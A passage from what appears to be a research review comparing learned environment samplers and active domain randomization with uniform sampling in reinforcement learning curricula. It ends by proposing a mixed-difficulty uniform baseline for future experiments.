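Learned samplers have helped most when uniform sampling rarely produced environments from which the agent could learn. Sometimes the range was too hard for an agent early in training, as with Barkour or the box-pushing arm. In single-robot navigation, the agent had already mastered most of the range, and the sampler helped only in the worst cases. A designer can check for both problems with little compute by running a partly trained agent in a few thousand random environments and plotting the success rates. If most are near 0 or 1, a learned sampler has room to improve on uniform sampling.

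Uniform sampling did about as well as learned sampling in simple mazes, and on average success with a single robot. Monette and colleagues report the same pattern in the wider literature, with uniform sampling competitive in simple environments but worse in more complex ones. However, choosing random maps by learnability didn't help in the Craftax experiments with DiCode, so complexity alone doesn't guarantee a gain. Uniform sampling was also competitive with teachers that lacked the information they needed about which tasks were easy.

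None of these studies tested active domain randomization, so the direct evidence that it beats uniform sampling comes mainly from Mehta and colleagues' experiments. A new test should include uniform sampling over mixed difficulties as a second baseline. If active domain randomization beat uniform sampling at full difficulty but not over mixed difficulties, the gain could come from easier practice rather than from the discriminator.
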